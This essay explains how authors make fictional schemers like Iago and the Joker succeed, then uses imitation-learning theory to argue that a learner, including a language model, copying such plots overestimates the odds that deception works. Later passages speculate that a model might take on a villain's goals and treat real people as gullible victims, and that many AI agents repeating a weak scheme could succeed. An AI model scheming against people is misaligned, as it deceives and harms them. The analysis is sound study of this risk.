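# Why fictional villains' plans succeed, and what people and language models learn from copying them

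## How authors make a schemer's plan succeed

A schemer is anyone, real or fictional, who pursues a goal through a hidden plan against others. Fictional schemers work under unusual conditions because the author is plotting too. In *Cheap Plot Tricks, Plot Holes, and Narrative Design*, the narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan (2009) distinguishes the plotting of the author, who wants to give the reader a certain experience, from the plotting of the characters, who want to control each other and the accidents of life. Her article is about the problems that arise when the two conflict, but a successful villain's goals mostly fit the author's. Iago wants to ruin Othello and Shakespeare wants a tragedy, so for four acts Iago gets help that no real plotter could count on.

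Authors help a schemer's plan succeed through contrivance, which is an event or choice that happens because the plot needs it, not because it is likely. A reader can roughly measure contrivance by going through the plan one move at a time and separating what the schemer does from what merely happens in his favour.

### Iago's plot in *Othello*

Othello is a Moorish general in the service of Venice who has secretly married Desdemona, a senator's daughter. His ensign, Iago, hates him for making Michael Cassio lieutenant, and sets out to convince Othello that Desdemona and Cassio are lovers. Iago uses Roderigo, a rich and foolish suitor of Desdemona's, and his own wife Emilia, who is Desdemona's attendant and knows nothing of the plan. Bianca is Cassio's mistress. The plot against the marriage unfolds on Cyprus in less than two days.

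| What Iago does | What has to happen without him | What a real target might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Gets Cassio drunk on guard duty and sends Roderigo to pick a fight with him | Cassio takes more wine after refusing it, wounds a prominent man, and cannot say whom he was chasing | Stopped at one cup, or looked for the man who started the brawl |
| Advises Cassio to win his post back through Desdemona | Desdemona pleads for Cassio at every opportunity, and Cassio slips away when Othello comes near | Waited, since Emilia tells Cassio that Othello already means to reinstate him |
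| Hints to Othello that the two are lovers | Othello trusts a man whom he passed over in Cassio's favour | Asked who saw what, and when |
| Obtains Desdemona's handkerchief, Othello's first gift to her | Desdemona drops it, Othello says to let it alone, and Emilia picks it up and hands it over | Gone back for it (Desdemona) or returned it (Emilia) |
| Claims to have seen Cassio wipe his beard with it, and leaves it in Cassio's room | Othello forgets where he last saw it, and Cassio keeps it without finding the owner | Asked Cassio about it |
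| Has Othello watch from hiding while Cassio jokes about Bianca | Othello takes the jokes to be about Desdemona, and Bianca walks in with the handkerchief | Stepped out and asked Cassio |

The handkerchief matters most, and Iago has least to do with getting it. Emilia says he has asked her a hundred times to steal it, but those requests came to nothing, and she gets it only because it falls on the floor. In Shakespeare's source, an Italian tale by Giraldi Cinthio, the ensign who became Iago steals the handkerchief himself while Desdemona is holding his small daughter. Shakespeare replaced the theft with an accident, which also gave him a witness, Emilia, who can expose Iago whenever Shakespeare is ready to have her speak.

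Until then, Emilia keeps quiet. In the 1623 text (Bodleian Libraries, *The Bodleian First Folio*), Desdemona asks her where the handkerchief could have gone, and Emilia answers that she does not know. She watches Othello demand it in a rage and remarks that he seems jealous, but still does not say that her husband has it. She reveals this two acts later, beside Desdemona's body, and the plot is over within minutes.

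Othello never asks Cassio about the accusation either. Before the attempt on Cassio's life, Iago reflects that Othello might tell Cassio about it, which would put Iago in great danger. Desdemona proposes the obvious test ("Send for the man and ask him") only when Othello has come to kill her and believes Cassio is already dead. When Othello finally asks Cassio how he got the handkerchief, Cassio answers at once that he found it in his room.

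A. C. Bradley wrote in *Shakespearean Tragedy* (1905) that "the skill of Iago was extraordinary, but so was his good fortune." He lists what could have ended the plot and Iago's life: a chance word from Desdemona, a chance meeting between Othello and Cassio, or a question that anyone but Othello would have asked. Instead, Cassio walks in while Othello is unconscious, and Bianca arrives exactly when Iago can use her. Bradley also noticed a mistake by Iago that most audiences miss. Iago says he saw Cassio with the handkerchief "today", but Desdemona dropped it in front of Othello less than an hour earlier, and it is in Iago's own pocket as he tells the lie.

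Thomas Rymer, a lawyer turned critic who despised the play Bradley revered, had made many of the same observations two centuries earlier in *A Short View of Tragedy* (1693). He pointed out that Desdemona and Cassio had no time for an affair. They sailed from Venice in different ships, Desdemona and Othello spend their first night together on Cyprus, and Iago starts on Othello the next morning. Yet Othello raves about her stolen hours of lust as if the marriage were years old. Rymer said a sensible husband would have put a guard on Cassio, locked up Desdemona, or watched them both for another day or two. One moral he drew was that husbands should wait for mathematical proof before their jealousy turns tragic.

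Rymer's objections need to be read with care. Franca Rossi (2011), in *Before the «Critick», John Dennis*, points to his blatant racism and his habit of misstating the plot when it suited him. Many of the "improbabilities" he lists are that Venice would employ a Moor as a general, that a senator's daughter would love one, or that a soldier could be a liar. These complaints about race and social type have no bearing on whether Iago's plan would work, but anyone can check his objections about timing and evidence against the text. Rossi reports that T. S. Eliot, in 1932, knew of no cogent refutation of Rymer's case against *Othello*, although other readers have thought Rymer the worst critic who ever wrote. An enemy of the play and an admirer both noticed the same gaps, which is better evidence than either reader's objections would be alone.

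One defence of Iago's plan is that he is an opportunist. He needs something to turn up, though not necessarily a dropped handkerchief at that moment, and he is quick to exploit whatever does. If a critic counts every accident that Iago profits from as a condition of his success, the plan will look less likely than it was, since any run of events looks unlikely when described in enough detail. I think this defence works for Bianca's entrance and partly for the handkerchief. It does not work for the other characters' silence. Othello, Cassio, Desdemona and Emilia are in and out of the same fortress, and each knows part of the story, but no two of them compare what they know until Desdemona is dying. Iago can encourage that silence, but he can't enforce it.

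### The Joker's timing in *The Dark Knight*

The Joker's schemes in Christopher Nolan's film *The Dark Knight* (2008) depend on exact timing, unlike Iago's. In the opening bank robbery, the Joker kills one accomplice by having a school bus reverse through the front of the bank and hit him. The driver, another member of the gang, gets out and helps load the money. The Joker then shoots the driver, drives the bus out and joins a line of other school buses just as the police arrive. For this to work, the first man has to be standing in the right spot when the bus comes through, even though a bank manager with a shotgun has just held the robbers up for an unpredictable length of time. The line of buses has to be passing with a gap in it, and none of the drivers behind can report that the bus in front of them came out of a bank.

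In the middle of the film, the Joker's plan depends on his being arrested. He attacks a police convoy, loses, and goes to a cell. Gordon, the policeman who arrests him, realizes too late that he wanted this because the mob's accountant was in the same building. For the plan to work, the Joker has to climb unhurt out of an overturned truck during a battle in which any policeman might shoot him, and Batman has to swerve instead of running him down. The police have to lock up one of the Joker's men nearby, with a bomb sewn into his abdomen, and fail to get him to a hospital when he complains of pain. A detective has to lose his temper and come within the Joker's reach. The other officers have to give the Joker a telephone, which he uses to set off the bomb, and the blast has to leave him on his feet. The plan needs all of these things to happen, so each one makes success less likely.

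Later the Joker tells Harvey Dent, the district attorney he is trying to corrupt, that he has no plans and just does things. Parts of the film support this claim, and as with Iago, an improviser needs fewer coincidences than a planner. But somebody had to put a telephone inside another man's body beforehand, and the scheme required both men to enter the same building as prisoners and the Joker to leave it alive.

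### The author's tools

Ryan traces much of this to the order in which people make stories up. In her account, most storytellers imagine a climactic scene first and then build a chain of causes that leads to it. Her example is Little Red Riding Hood. The wolf is hungry and the girl is standing in front of him in the forest, yet he runs ahead, eats the grandmother and waits in her bed, because the teller wanted the scene in the bed. A real planner has to work forwards, towards a future that nobody has settled, whereas a villain in a story built backwards seems to foresee things that his author had already decided. The villain's success is an authored success, meaning that the author granted it by arranging the world of the story around the plan.

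Authors make a scheme succeed in large part by writing cooperative victims, targets who fail to check, ask, refuse or report when a real person probably would. Such victims were so familiar in older drama that in 1934 the Shakespeare scholar Elmer Stoll named the device the "calumniator credited", in which one character slanders a second to a third, who believes it without proof or serious investigation. Ryan, who mentions Othello as a case, explains that in life we would conclude that the believer was naïve or stupid, but in the theatre we set the question aside in exchange for the interesting complications that follow. If Ryan is right, Othello's belief is not, and was never meant to be, evidence of how often husbands believe such stories.

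Real people do trust their colleagues and sometimes fail to check what they say. In fiction, the author makes this failure reliable, so that nobody checks until the plot requires it.

Ryan treats coincidence as the accidental meeting of two independent chains of causes, which makes it inherently improbable. She takes her standard from the *Poetics*, where Aristotle says the poet's job is to tell the kind of thing that would probably or necessarily happen. He thought most highly of discoveries that arise from the events themselves. He thought least of those that depend on tokens and external signs, such as the scar that identifies Ulysses, so a dropped handkerchief is a weak device by his standard.

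Aristotle's "probability", though, refers to what seems plausible to an audience, not to how often something happens. Rossi answers Rymer with Aristotle's principle that a likely impossibility is better than an unlikely possibility, and the example is Desdemona's adultery. The play's timeline leaves no time for it, yet audiences accept that Othello believes in it. An author can therefore satisfy Aristotle completely just by making each event *seem* to follow from the last. Bradley similarly admits that all of Iago's luck feels natural in the theatre because the dramatist's art is so strong.

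Ryan adds that readers tolerate a coincidence that creates a conflict more readily than one that resolves it. By the climax they have partly forgotten the early coincidences, but they remember the god who descends at the end to rescue the hero. She is writing about plots in general, but the same seems to apply to villains' lucky breaks, which come early and make trouble. Audiences forgive these breaks and then forget them, though anyone who wanted to copy the plan would need to notice them.

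Flaws in a plot are even harder to notice in film. A reader can stop and turn back, but a viewer who puzzles over the last scene misses the present one. Ryan thinks this is why scriptwriters get away with plot holes, which she defines as gaps in a story's logic or motivation. *The Dark Knight* has a well-known one. The Joker invades a penthouse party to find Dent, who is hidden in another room. He throws a woman out of a window, Batman jumps after her and saves her, and Nolan cuts to another scene. The Joker evidently failed to find Dent and got away somehow, but the viewer sees neither the failure nor the escape.

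Leaving out failures is probably the easiest technique an author has. Shakespeare uses it more lightly when Emilia reveals, in half a line about a hundred requests, that Iago had been trying and failing to get the handkerchief for some time. Iago's first move in the play, rousing Desdemona's father against Othello, also fails, this time onstage, when the Duke takes Othello's side. The failure does Iago no harm, and nobody ever looks into who was shouting under the father's window.

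That immunity can become plot armor, the protection a character has from the likely consequences of risks and mistakes because he is still needed for the story. The lie about the beard is one example. Another is the hospital scene, where the Joker hands Dent a loaded gun and survives only because Dent tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot him and it lands in the Joker's favour. A real schemer who regularly took that bet would soon be killed, but the film needed the Joker to survive past the second act.

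Authors also skip most of the preparation. By the end of *The Dark Knight*, the Joker has wired a hospital with explosives and filled the holds of two ferries with them. This would take suppliers, labourers, vehicles and many hours in places where other people are on duty, and each of those is a chance for someone to reveal the plan. Nolan shows almost none of this work. Iago's plan in *Othello* needs just as much preparation, though it is less visible. Everyone in the play calls him honest, and the plot could not start without that reputation. In real life he would need years of reliable behaviour to earn it, but Shakespeare has him start the play with it.

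These examples cannot show how common such plotting is in fiction at large. Ryan catalogued examples that had made her groan, and she ends by asking readers to send in more. *Othello* and *The Dark Knight* are good illustrations because their plot mechanics are easy to see, but they are only two plots. They do show that a plan can hold audiences' interest for years, or for centuries, while depending on events that the schemer could neither cause nor expect.

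### Characters cleverer than their authors

Villains of this kind often seem more intelligent than any real person, including whoever wrote them. The science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that an author could write such a character. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* states his point as a limit on realistic characters, because you would have to be as smart as a much smarter character to know how they would think. The entry compares this to predicting the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Anyone who could predict every move could play equally well by making those moves. An ordinary player can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

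A novelist has the same problem with a mastermind. He can always write that the mastermind wins, but it is hard to work out the moves that lead to the win. Authors have several ways around this difficulty that are not available to a real planner.

One method is to spend more time on the plan than the character appears to. Writing Excuses' *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are* sets an exercise in which the writer solves a character's problem off the top of his head, spends a week thinking and researching, and then compares the solutions. In the story, the character appears to think of the best one in a moment. This is the most honest of the methods, because the reasoning is real and only its speed is invented. A person who copies such a character's confidence in quick decisions is copying a speed the writer didn't have.

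Authors can also give a schemer the right answer because they already know it. The NESS (2021) argues that it is no great feat for Sherlock Holmes to always find the culprit, since Conan Doyle knew who did it. The article instead praises the way Holmes works through a problem. A villain's guesses about people can be right for the same reason. Iago correctly judges that Othello will take hints for proof, but Shakespeare wrote both Iago's judgement and Othello.

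The third advantage is that the author controls the facts. If the villain's plan needs a guard to be asleep or a letter to go astray, the author can go back and add that to an earlier chapter. A plan that failed in the first draft can then succeed in the second without being changed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and wrote a long Harry Potter novel, tried to hold fiction to a stricter standard in his *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* (2014). In the genre he helped to start, according to the Alignment Forum, characters solve problems by thinking, and readers have a fair chance to find the answer first. He advises authors to give each character a mind of his own and ask what that person would actually do. Many villains' plans would fail if authors asked this about the victims. In *Othello*, for example, Emilia's silence throughout the third and fourth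 acts would be hard to justify.

Even in the fair version, the author chooses a problem that has a solution and supplies the clues needed to solve it. Real problems may lack either one. And unless the novelist has researched a method that works, the solution has been tested only on readers.

Still, Iago's ways of manipulating people would be intelligent outside the play too. He fits each lie to the listener. He gives Cassio advice that sounds reasonable, so anyone who looked into it would see a friend being helpful. With Othello, he hints and then pretends to hold back, so that Othello draws the conclusion himself and defends it as his own. He exploits Desdemona's generosity, because the more kindly she pleads for Cassio, the guiltier she looks. The Joker similarly understands that Batman will not kill, and takes risks because of it. A reader can learn from these schemers what a manipulator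 looks for and tries, but not reliably how often it works, because the author had no need to get that right.

### Arranged failure

An author who needs the villain to win in the middle of the story usually also needs him to lose at the end, and arranges both. Peter Anspach (1996), in *Top 100 Things I'd Do If I Ever Became An Evil Overlord*, listed the mistakes that bring villains down, written as resolutions by a would-be tyrant who has noticed that villains always make the same basic ones. He will not gloat over his enemies before killing them. If a captured hero asks him to explain the plan, he will say no and shoot the hero. He will not spare weaker enemies to show he doesn't fear them, or build a machine that is indestructible except for one small spot. The last step of his plans will be something like pushing a button, not aligning twelve magic stones during an eclipse. The screenwriter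 John August (2005), in *No, Mr. Bond. I expect you to die!*, recommended the list to other writers as a checklist and found it alarming how many villains fall into the same traps.

The list is a joke, and good evidence only of how well audiences know these endings. But each mistake on it is useful to the author. The villain explains his plan because the audience has to hear it. He spares the hero because the story isn't over. The fortress has a weak spot because a handful of people must be able to destroy it. Like the dropped handkerchief, which wasn't based on how real marriages end, hardly any of these mistakes come from watching how real tyrants fall.

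Iago's exposure is partly contrived too. Emilia's outburst follows from her character, and Aristotle might have approved of it, but the confirming evidence comes from letters explaining the plots, which are found in the dead Roderigo's pocket. Ryan's catalogue of cheap tricks includes the stray letter, which brings private information into the wrong hands. In *The Dark Knight*, the Joker gives the passengers of each of two ferries the means to blow up the other and expects one group to do it before midnight. One boat is full of convicts and the other of ordinary citizens, and both groups refuse. Perhaps real passengers would refuse too, but Nolan needed these passengers to, so their refusal is no better as evidence about crowds than the detective's lost temper is about policemen.

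Someone who copies a fictional schemer therefore learns to underestimate some risks and overestimate others. The story makes it look easy to be believed and to get away with a first mistake, and it makes the end look dangerous for reasons, such as boasting, that a real schemer may never encounter. Allowing for the villain's luck won't correct this, because some of his defeats are as artificial as his victories. Studying his mistakes won't correct it either. A few of Anspach's resolutions are sensible for anyone in charge, such as believing a trusted lieutenant who reports that the battle is going badly. Many of the others remove a blunder but still depend on a cooperative victim. For example, if the hero telephones, the reformed overlord plans to say that he has seen the error of his ways and would like a few months alone to think. Anspach adds that heroes are incredibly gullible in this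 regard.

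## What theory says about learning from arranged successes

Researchers have faced a version of this problem when building imitation learners, systems that learn to reproduce the behaviour in their examples, as a language model does when it learns to predict text. Some examples may have succeeded by luck, and others may come from a teacher whose surroundings differed from the learner's. A fictional scheme has both defects. The researchers mostly had games and walking robots in mind, so applying their theorems to a villain like Iago requires further argument.

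### How a fixed ending changes the odds

The usual formal model is a Markov decision process. A *state* is how things stand at one moment, including who knows what, who trusts whom, and who has Desdemona's handkerchief. An *action* is something the schemer can do in that state, and his *policy* is his rule for choosing actions. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which the world, including other people, responds to each action. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the schemer takes action a in state s. The schemer controls his policy but not the dynamics. For example, Iago's policy leads him to lie to Othello, but whether Othello believes him depends on the dynamics.

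Suppose an author has settled on an ending, E, in which the plan works. A reader who looks only at stories that end in E is conditioning on the outcome, and what he sees is a different probability, P(s′|s,a,E). By the definition of conditional probability,

P(s′|s,a,E) = P(s′ and E|s,a) / P(E|s,a)

The numerator is the chance that s′ comes next and the story then ends in E. If s′ includes everything about the past that still matters to the ending, this equals P(s′|s,a) times P(E|s′). Bayes' rule then gives

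P(s′|s,a,E) = P(s′|s,a) · P(E|s′) / P(E|s,a)

The first factor is the real dynamics. The second is the chance of the ending after s′ has happened, divided by the chance beforehand. This fraction is above 1 for lucky breaks and below 1 for setbacks, so lucky breaks happen more often in the story than they really would, and setbacks less often.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a listener believes a certain lie 20% of the time, and the plan succeeds half the time when he believes it and 1% of the time when he doesn't. The plan then succeeds in 10.8% of cases, and the listener believed the lie in 93% of those. Anyone who studied only the successes would conclude that the lie hardly ever fails.

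The same rule applies to the schemer's choices:

P(a|s,E) = P(a|s) · P(E|s,a) / P(E|s)

Copying a winner is partly sensible, because successful schemers are more likely than schemers in general to have taken effective actions. An imitator can tell the same lie as the winner, but he can't ensure that his own listener is one of the 20% who believe it.

Conditioning on success is a fairly mild model of what authors do, because authors can also include events that could never happen. Conditioning amounts to watching real life and discarding the failures, so an event with zero probability still has zero probability afterward.

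### A five-step plan

The errors compound when a plan has several steps. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of working. The whole plan then has about a 3% chance of success (0.5⁵). But suppose it succeeds in 80% of the stories about it, and a naive learner treats those stories as a fair sample of life. If the learner assumes that all five steps are equally likely to work, it will infer that each works about 96% of the time, since 0.96⁵ is roughly 0.8.

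A more careful learner could count how often each step works. If the plans in the other 20% of stories fail the way real ones do, the first step works in 90% of the stories, and the fifth works in 99% of the stories that reach it. This learner has a more detailed picture than the first learner but reaches the same wrong success rate for the whole plan.

Either learner will turn down a dull plan that works 30% of the time for an exciting one that works 3% of the time, because the exciting plan succeeds in 80% of the stories. Reading ten thousand stories with the same share of successes only makes the learner more certain of the 80% figure.

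### Copying lucky gamblers

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies programs that deliberately condition on success. The best known is the Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021). It learns from records of past play to predict which action a player took, given the state and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To get good play, the user asks for a high return, and the program takes the actions that usually went with one.

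Their simplest test is a gambling game with three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are bets that lose money on average. The training records come from a player who chose at random. When the user asks for a return of 1, the program looks to the records that ended with 1. In two thirds of them the player took the safe action, and in the other third the player made one of the bets and won. The program copies those proportions. The bet returns −2.5 on average, so the program's average return is

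(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

It could have received 1 every time. The figures fit a bet that wins 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, and the records that ended with 1 include none of the losses. Paster and colleagues point out that even infinite data would not fix this.

The copier still does better than the player it learned from. The three actions average −5, −2.5 and 1, so choosing at random loses about 2.2 a game. Imitating winners removed most of that loss, but the copier did worse than it would have by always choosing the third action.

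Their theorem identifies which goals a learner of this kind can reach reliably. A goal is *consistently achievable* if the learner always ends up with the outcome it was aiming for. Assume the learner has unlimited data and remembers everything that has happened so far. Then it can consistently achieve a goal if, and only if,

P(next state | history, goal reached) = P(next state | history)

In other words, someone who knows what has happened so far must learn nothing more about how the world responds from hearing that the goal was reached. In the Bayes formula, the fraction must equal 1 at every step. The goal "place the bet" meets this condition, but "win the bet" does not. A schemer's goal of telling a lie also meets it, but the goal of being believed, which makes the plan worth copying, does not.

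They tested the idea on the gambling game and two harder tasks. One was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The other was Connect Four against an opponent who plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time he fails to put a piece in the rightmost column when he should. Half of the Connect Four records came from a nearly perfect player, and the rest came from one who stacked pieces on the right and hoped not to be blocked. This second player wins only when the opponent fails to block him, so the opponent fails to block in every record of his wins.

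The best possible average return is 1 on every task. Conservative Q-Learning is an established method that estimates each action's average value, and Paster and colleagues propose ESPER as the remedy.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues report two Connect Four results for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in their table and at most 0.2 in their discussion. The lower one looks more likely to be correct, because a simpler network they trained in the same way scored 0.24. For the game 2048, they gave the program twenty times as much data, and it played no better.

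ESPER sorts the records into groups before any copying starts. The training penalizes the sorter whenever knowing a record's group would help to predict how the world responded, which pushes it to group records by what the player did, regardless of his luck. The program then calculates each group's average return and learns to imitate with that average as the target. In the gambling game, winning and losing bets can go into the same group, labelled with their average return of −2.5, so a program that aims for a return of 1 doesn't make those bets.

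This remedy works only if the records include the losing bets. Grouping fictional schemes by method and averaging their endings would just recover the 80% that the writers chose, because the real failures were never written down.

### Later work on imitating success

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker case. One action has a 1% chance of a reward of 100, and another always gives 10. The gamble is worth only 1 on average, but a learner that aims for the highest return in its records will choose it. The paper says a good policy should maximize over what the agent controls and average over what it doesn't. Its method gives the learner a description of the future that leaves out everything due to chance.

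They also found an error in an early version of the Paster theorem, which had assumed that the history before the current state could be ignored. Paster and colleagues corrected it. Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER can merge two very different kinds of behaviour if they have the same average return.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that imitating high returns finds the best policy only when the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the records cover expert play, and each return has a single best action. A scheme against people doesn't meet the first condition, because people are far from deterministic.

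The best defence of imitating success is a proof by Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, that exactly copying the actions from successful attempts cannot produce a lower success rate than that of whoever made the attempts. The gain may be tiny. In his example, two slot machines pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Someone who has been choosing between them at random and starts to imitate his own wins raises his success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available improvement. How much imitation helps depends on how much the choice of action affects success, which Russo calls action-influence.

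The guarantee holds only if the successes come from the world the imitator will act in, and if "success" means what the imitator wants. Even then, Russo warns, successful records reflect both good choices and luck, and an imitator "cannot re-create the luck". He notes that this problem disappears when a language model generates text, because the text changes only when the model adds a word. A model writing a whole story also writes the victim's replies, so it can make the victim believe the lie, but it has no such control when it sends the same lie to a real person, who writes their own reply.

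Fiction also loses the protection of Russo's theorem in another way. Suppose authors give every plan an 80% chance of success. Then P(E|s,a) is the same for every plan, the fraction in the formula for actions equals 1, and action-influence is zero. Successful villains' plans would only reflect what authors like to write, and the learner would find out nothing about which plans work. Real authors are probably more likely to let plausible plans succeed, since audiences object to ridiculous ones, but a plan that seems plausible to an audience may not be effective.

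Setting the standard of success too high does harm even when the records are accurate. Russo imagines a hundred slot machines. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average but tend to pay almost nothing or almost 1, while the last reliably pays about 0.9. A learner that imitates everyone who cleared a fairly high bar ends up at the reliable machine. If the bar is very close to 1, the erratic machines clear it more often, and the learner does worse than it would by choosing at random. Villains in fiction typically want a kingdom or a city, and few thrillers follow schemers with modest aims.

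### When the teacher lives in a different world

In *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Gangwani and Peng (2020) dropped the assumption that teacher and learner face the same dynamics. They trained a simulated robot called Ant to walk under Earth's gravity, and the walking policy transferred poorly when they halved the gravity. They argue that a teacher's actions are not much use to a learner in a world with different dynamics, because the same action leads to a different state. Their method discards the actions and keeps only the states that the teacher passed through.

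Sometimes the learner can't follow the states either. In *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022) describe a teacher who crosses a grid diagonally and a learner who can move only up, down or sideways. The learner can head for the same corner but can't reproduce any of the teacher's steps. An imitator is in the same position when a scheme includes an event that only an author could supply.

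Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, put a limit on the damage. Their learner watches where the teacher spends its time and infers what rewards would explain it. It then matches the teacher's pattern of visits while acting as randomly as that allows. They compare a learner whose teacher shared its world with one whose teacher did not. The difference in total reward between the two is at most

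γ · R · d / (1 − γ)²

R is the size of the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The mismatch d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two worlds' probabilities for each possible next state, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. It ranges from 0 to 2.

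Suppose γ is 0.9, R is 1, and the worst case is a move that works 90% of the time for the teacher and 80% for the learner. Then d is 0.2 and the bound is 18. This is a weak guarantee, because total reward always lies between −10 and 10 with these settings, so the total rewards of two policies can't differ by more than 20.

The actual loss can be much smaller. Viano and colleagues give a three-state example where the loss is exactly γ · d / (1 − γ), or 1.8 with the same numbers. The teacher's best move fails one time in ten and leaves him stuck in a bad state, while the same move always works for the learner. But the learner tries to match where the teacher ended up, so it sends itself to the bad state a tenth of the time, copying what was only bad luck for the teacher.

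With fiction, the mismatch is usually reversed, because plans succeed more easily in the teacher's world than in the learner's. In the five-step plan, each step works 96% of the time in the stories and 50% in reality, so d is about 0.9. The bound is then 82, four times the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Because it is only an upper bound and applies only to this family of learners, it also doesn't show how much a language model would lose by imitating stories, or whether it would lose anything.

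How these researchers handled mismatch may be more useful here than the bound. Viano and colleagues have their learner infer rewards for states, not actions, because whether an action is good depends on the dynamics. Gangwani and Peng discarded the teacher's actions for the same reason. Both teams expected the teacher's goals to transfer to a world with different dynamics better than his methods would. If the same holds for stories, someone who imitates a fictional schemer could pick up his goals and willingness to try, but very little of his ability to succeed.

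Viano and colleagues also built a more cautious learner. During its training, an opponent sometimes takes control and makes the worst move available. In their simulated grids, the ordinary learner got steadily worse as the mismatch between the two worlds grew, while the cautious one kept performing well. When the worlds were nearly alike, the cautious learner sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The equivalent for a schemer would be planning for a victim who asks the right question at the worst moment.

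### Telling fiction from report

The naive learner mistakenly uses one set of dynamics for both stories and life. A learner that can tell fiction from report can keep two, P(s′|s,a,fiction) and P(s′|s,a,report), and use the second when it acts. It would then treat the 80% success rate as a convention of thrillers, like bursting into song in musicals, and choose the dull plan. This is the most serious objection to the five-step argument because, if it holds, a competent learner would never do the argument's arithmetic, even if that arithmetic is correct.

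The nearest theoretical support comes from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024). It explains that a model trained on many different agents learns to infer who is acting from an agent's actions, and predicts the next actions accordingly. The paper did not study genre, but a model that can work out a player's strength from his opening moves could presumably work out a text's genre from its opening lines.

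They did study a drawback of such inferences, which is that a model also treats its own output as evidence. In one of their examples, someone asks a language model about a research paper. The model doesn't know the author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text the model is continuing, so the model goes on as if Maxwell were the author. A model that had just made a theatrical move might similarly take that move as a sign that it was in a thriller, and expect its target to behave like a victim in one. This is a guess based on the theory, and only experiments could show whether it happens.

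Keeping the two sets of dynamics apart also leaves one error uncorrected. Douglas and colleagues imagine a stock trader who always profits because private information tells him whether a stock is about to rise or fall. A model learns from records of his trades, which don't include that information. When the model trades for itself, it buys and sells at random and loses money half the time. Yet it predicts a profit from every trade, because every trade in the records was profitable.

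The trader is a real expert and his records are accurate, so labelling them as reports would not help. Fictional schemers have the same advantage because their authors give them the right answers, but an imitator doesn't get those answers.

Imitating winners can also make a learner too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the players choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart, because few players who start with a diamond go on to pick two more. A model that imitates the winners therefore usually starts with a heart, even though it would pick the other two diamonds if it started with one. It avoids a plan that needs several good moves in a row. Readers of thrillers are instead drawn to such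 plans, because their examples come from helpful authors rather than clumsy players.

### Trial and error, and many attempts

Douglas and colleagues proved that retraining the model on its own actions removes both problems in the long run. In the card game, the model starts with a diamond a third of the time after the first round of learning. As it repeatedly plays and learns from only the games it wins, the share rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. This happens because the model learns from its own games that it can reliably finish the sequence.

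Trial and error can correct the false expectations that come from stories just as quickly. Suppose the reader of thrillers is 99% sure that the five-step plan works 80% of the time, and gives a 1% chance to the true figure of 3%. Three failures in a row would have a probability of 0.8% if the plan worked 80% of the time, and 91% if it worked 3% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after three failures the reader should think the 3% figure slightly more likely than not, and after a fourth should be 85% sure of it.

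This correction depends on surviving failures and learning from them. A person caught trying to poison a rival does not get a second attempt. A language model that is never trained on the results of its schemes gets no lasting correction either, though it may detect a failure within a single task.

A bad plan can also succeed through repetition. If a schemer tries the 3% plan 50 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

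1 − (1 − 0.03125)⁵⁰ ≈ 80%

This happens to match the 80% implied by the stories. A plan that is foolish for one person to try can therefore be dangerous when many people or AI agents try it.

If each attempt has a 3% chance of working, fifty attempts have about an 80% chance of at least one success, but only if the attempts are independent. If the target notices one in ten failed attempts, and no attempt can work once he has noticed, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 24%. If he notices half of them, it falls to 6%. The chance also depends on who is targeted. If the plan always works on the most gullible 3% of people and never on anyone else, fifty attempts on fifty strangers still have about an 80% chance of at least one success, but fifty attempts on the same stranger have only a 3% chance.

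Repetition doesn't make the exciting plan the better choice either. Five independent attempts at the dull plan have an 83% chance of at least one success, and the target can notice at most five failures.

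## Experiments on what people learn from fiction

The naive thriller reader in the five-step example assumes that plans work as often in life as in stories. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption. Most of their experiments test whether fiction changes what people believe, but some test whether people get better at doing what they watch.

### Crime viewers and a mock crime

The American series *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*, in which forensic scientists solve murders, began in 2000. Some people feared that it would teach criminals how to hide their traces. Andreas Baranowski and colleagues tested this fear in a four-part study, *The CSI-education effect* (2018). *The CSI effect* (2017), from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, describes it as the first study of whether criminals could benefit from such dramas.

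The researchers began with police statistics from the United States and Germany, to see whether the share of crimes solved had changed after 2000. Luther's *CSI – Educating Criminals since 2000?* reports that American police solved a smaller share of murders and rapes than before, while German police solved a larger share of every type of crime except theft. So many things affect these rates that neither trend is much evidence about the effect of television.

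The team then interviewed 24 male convicts in German prisons. All of them had watched many episodes and thought a criminal could learn something from the series, but none had used it for his own crimes. They said they had learned from friends and acquaintances. The sample was again conditioned on the outcome, but here it included only failures. All the men had been caught, so anyone who had learned from television how to escape arrest would be missing.

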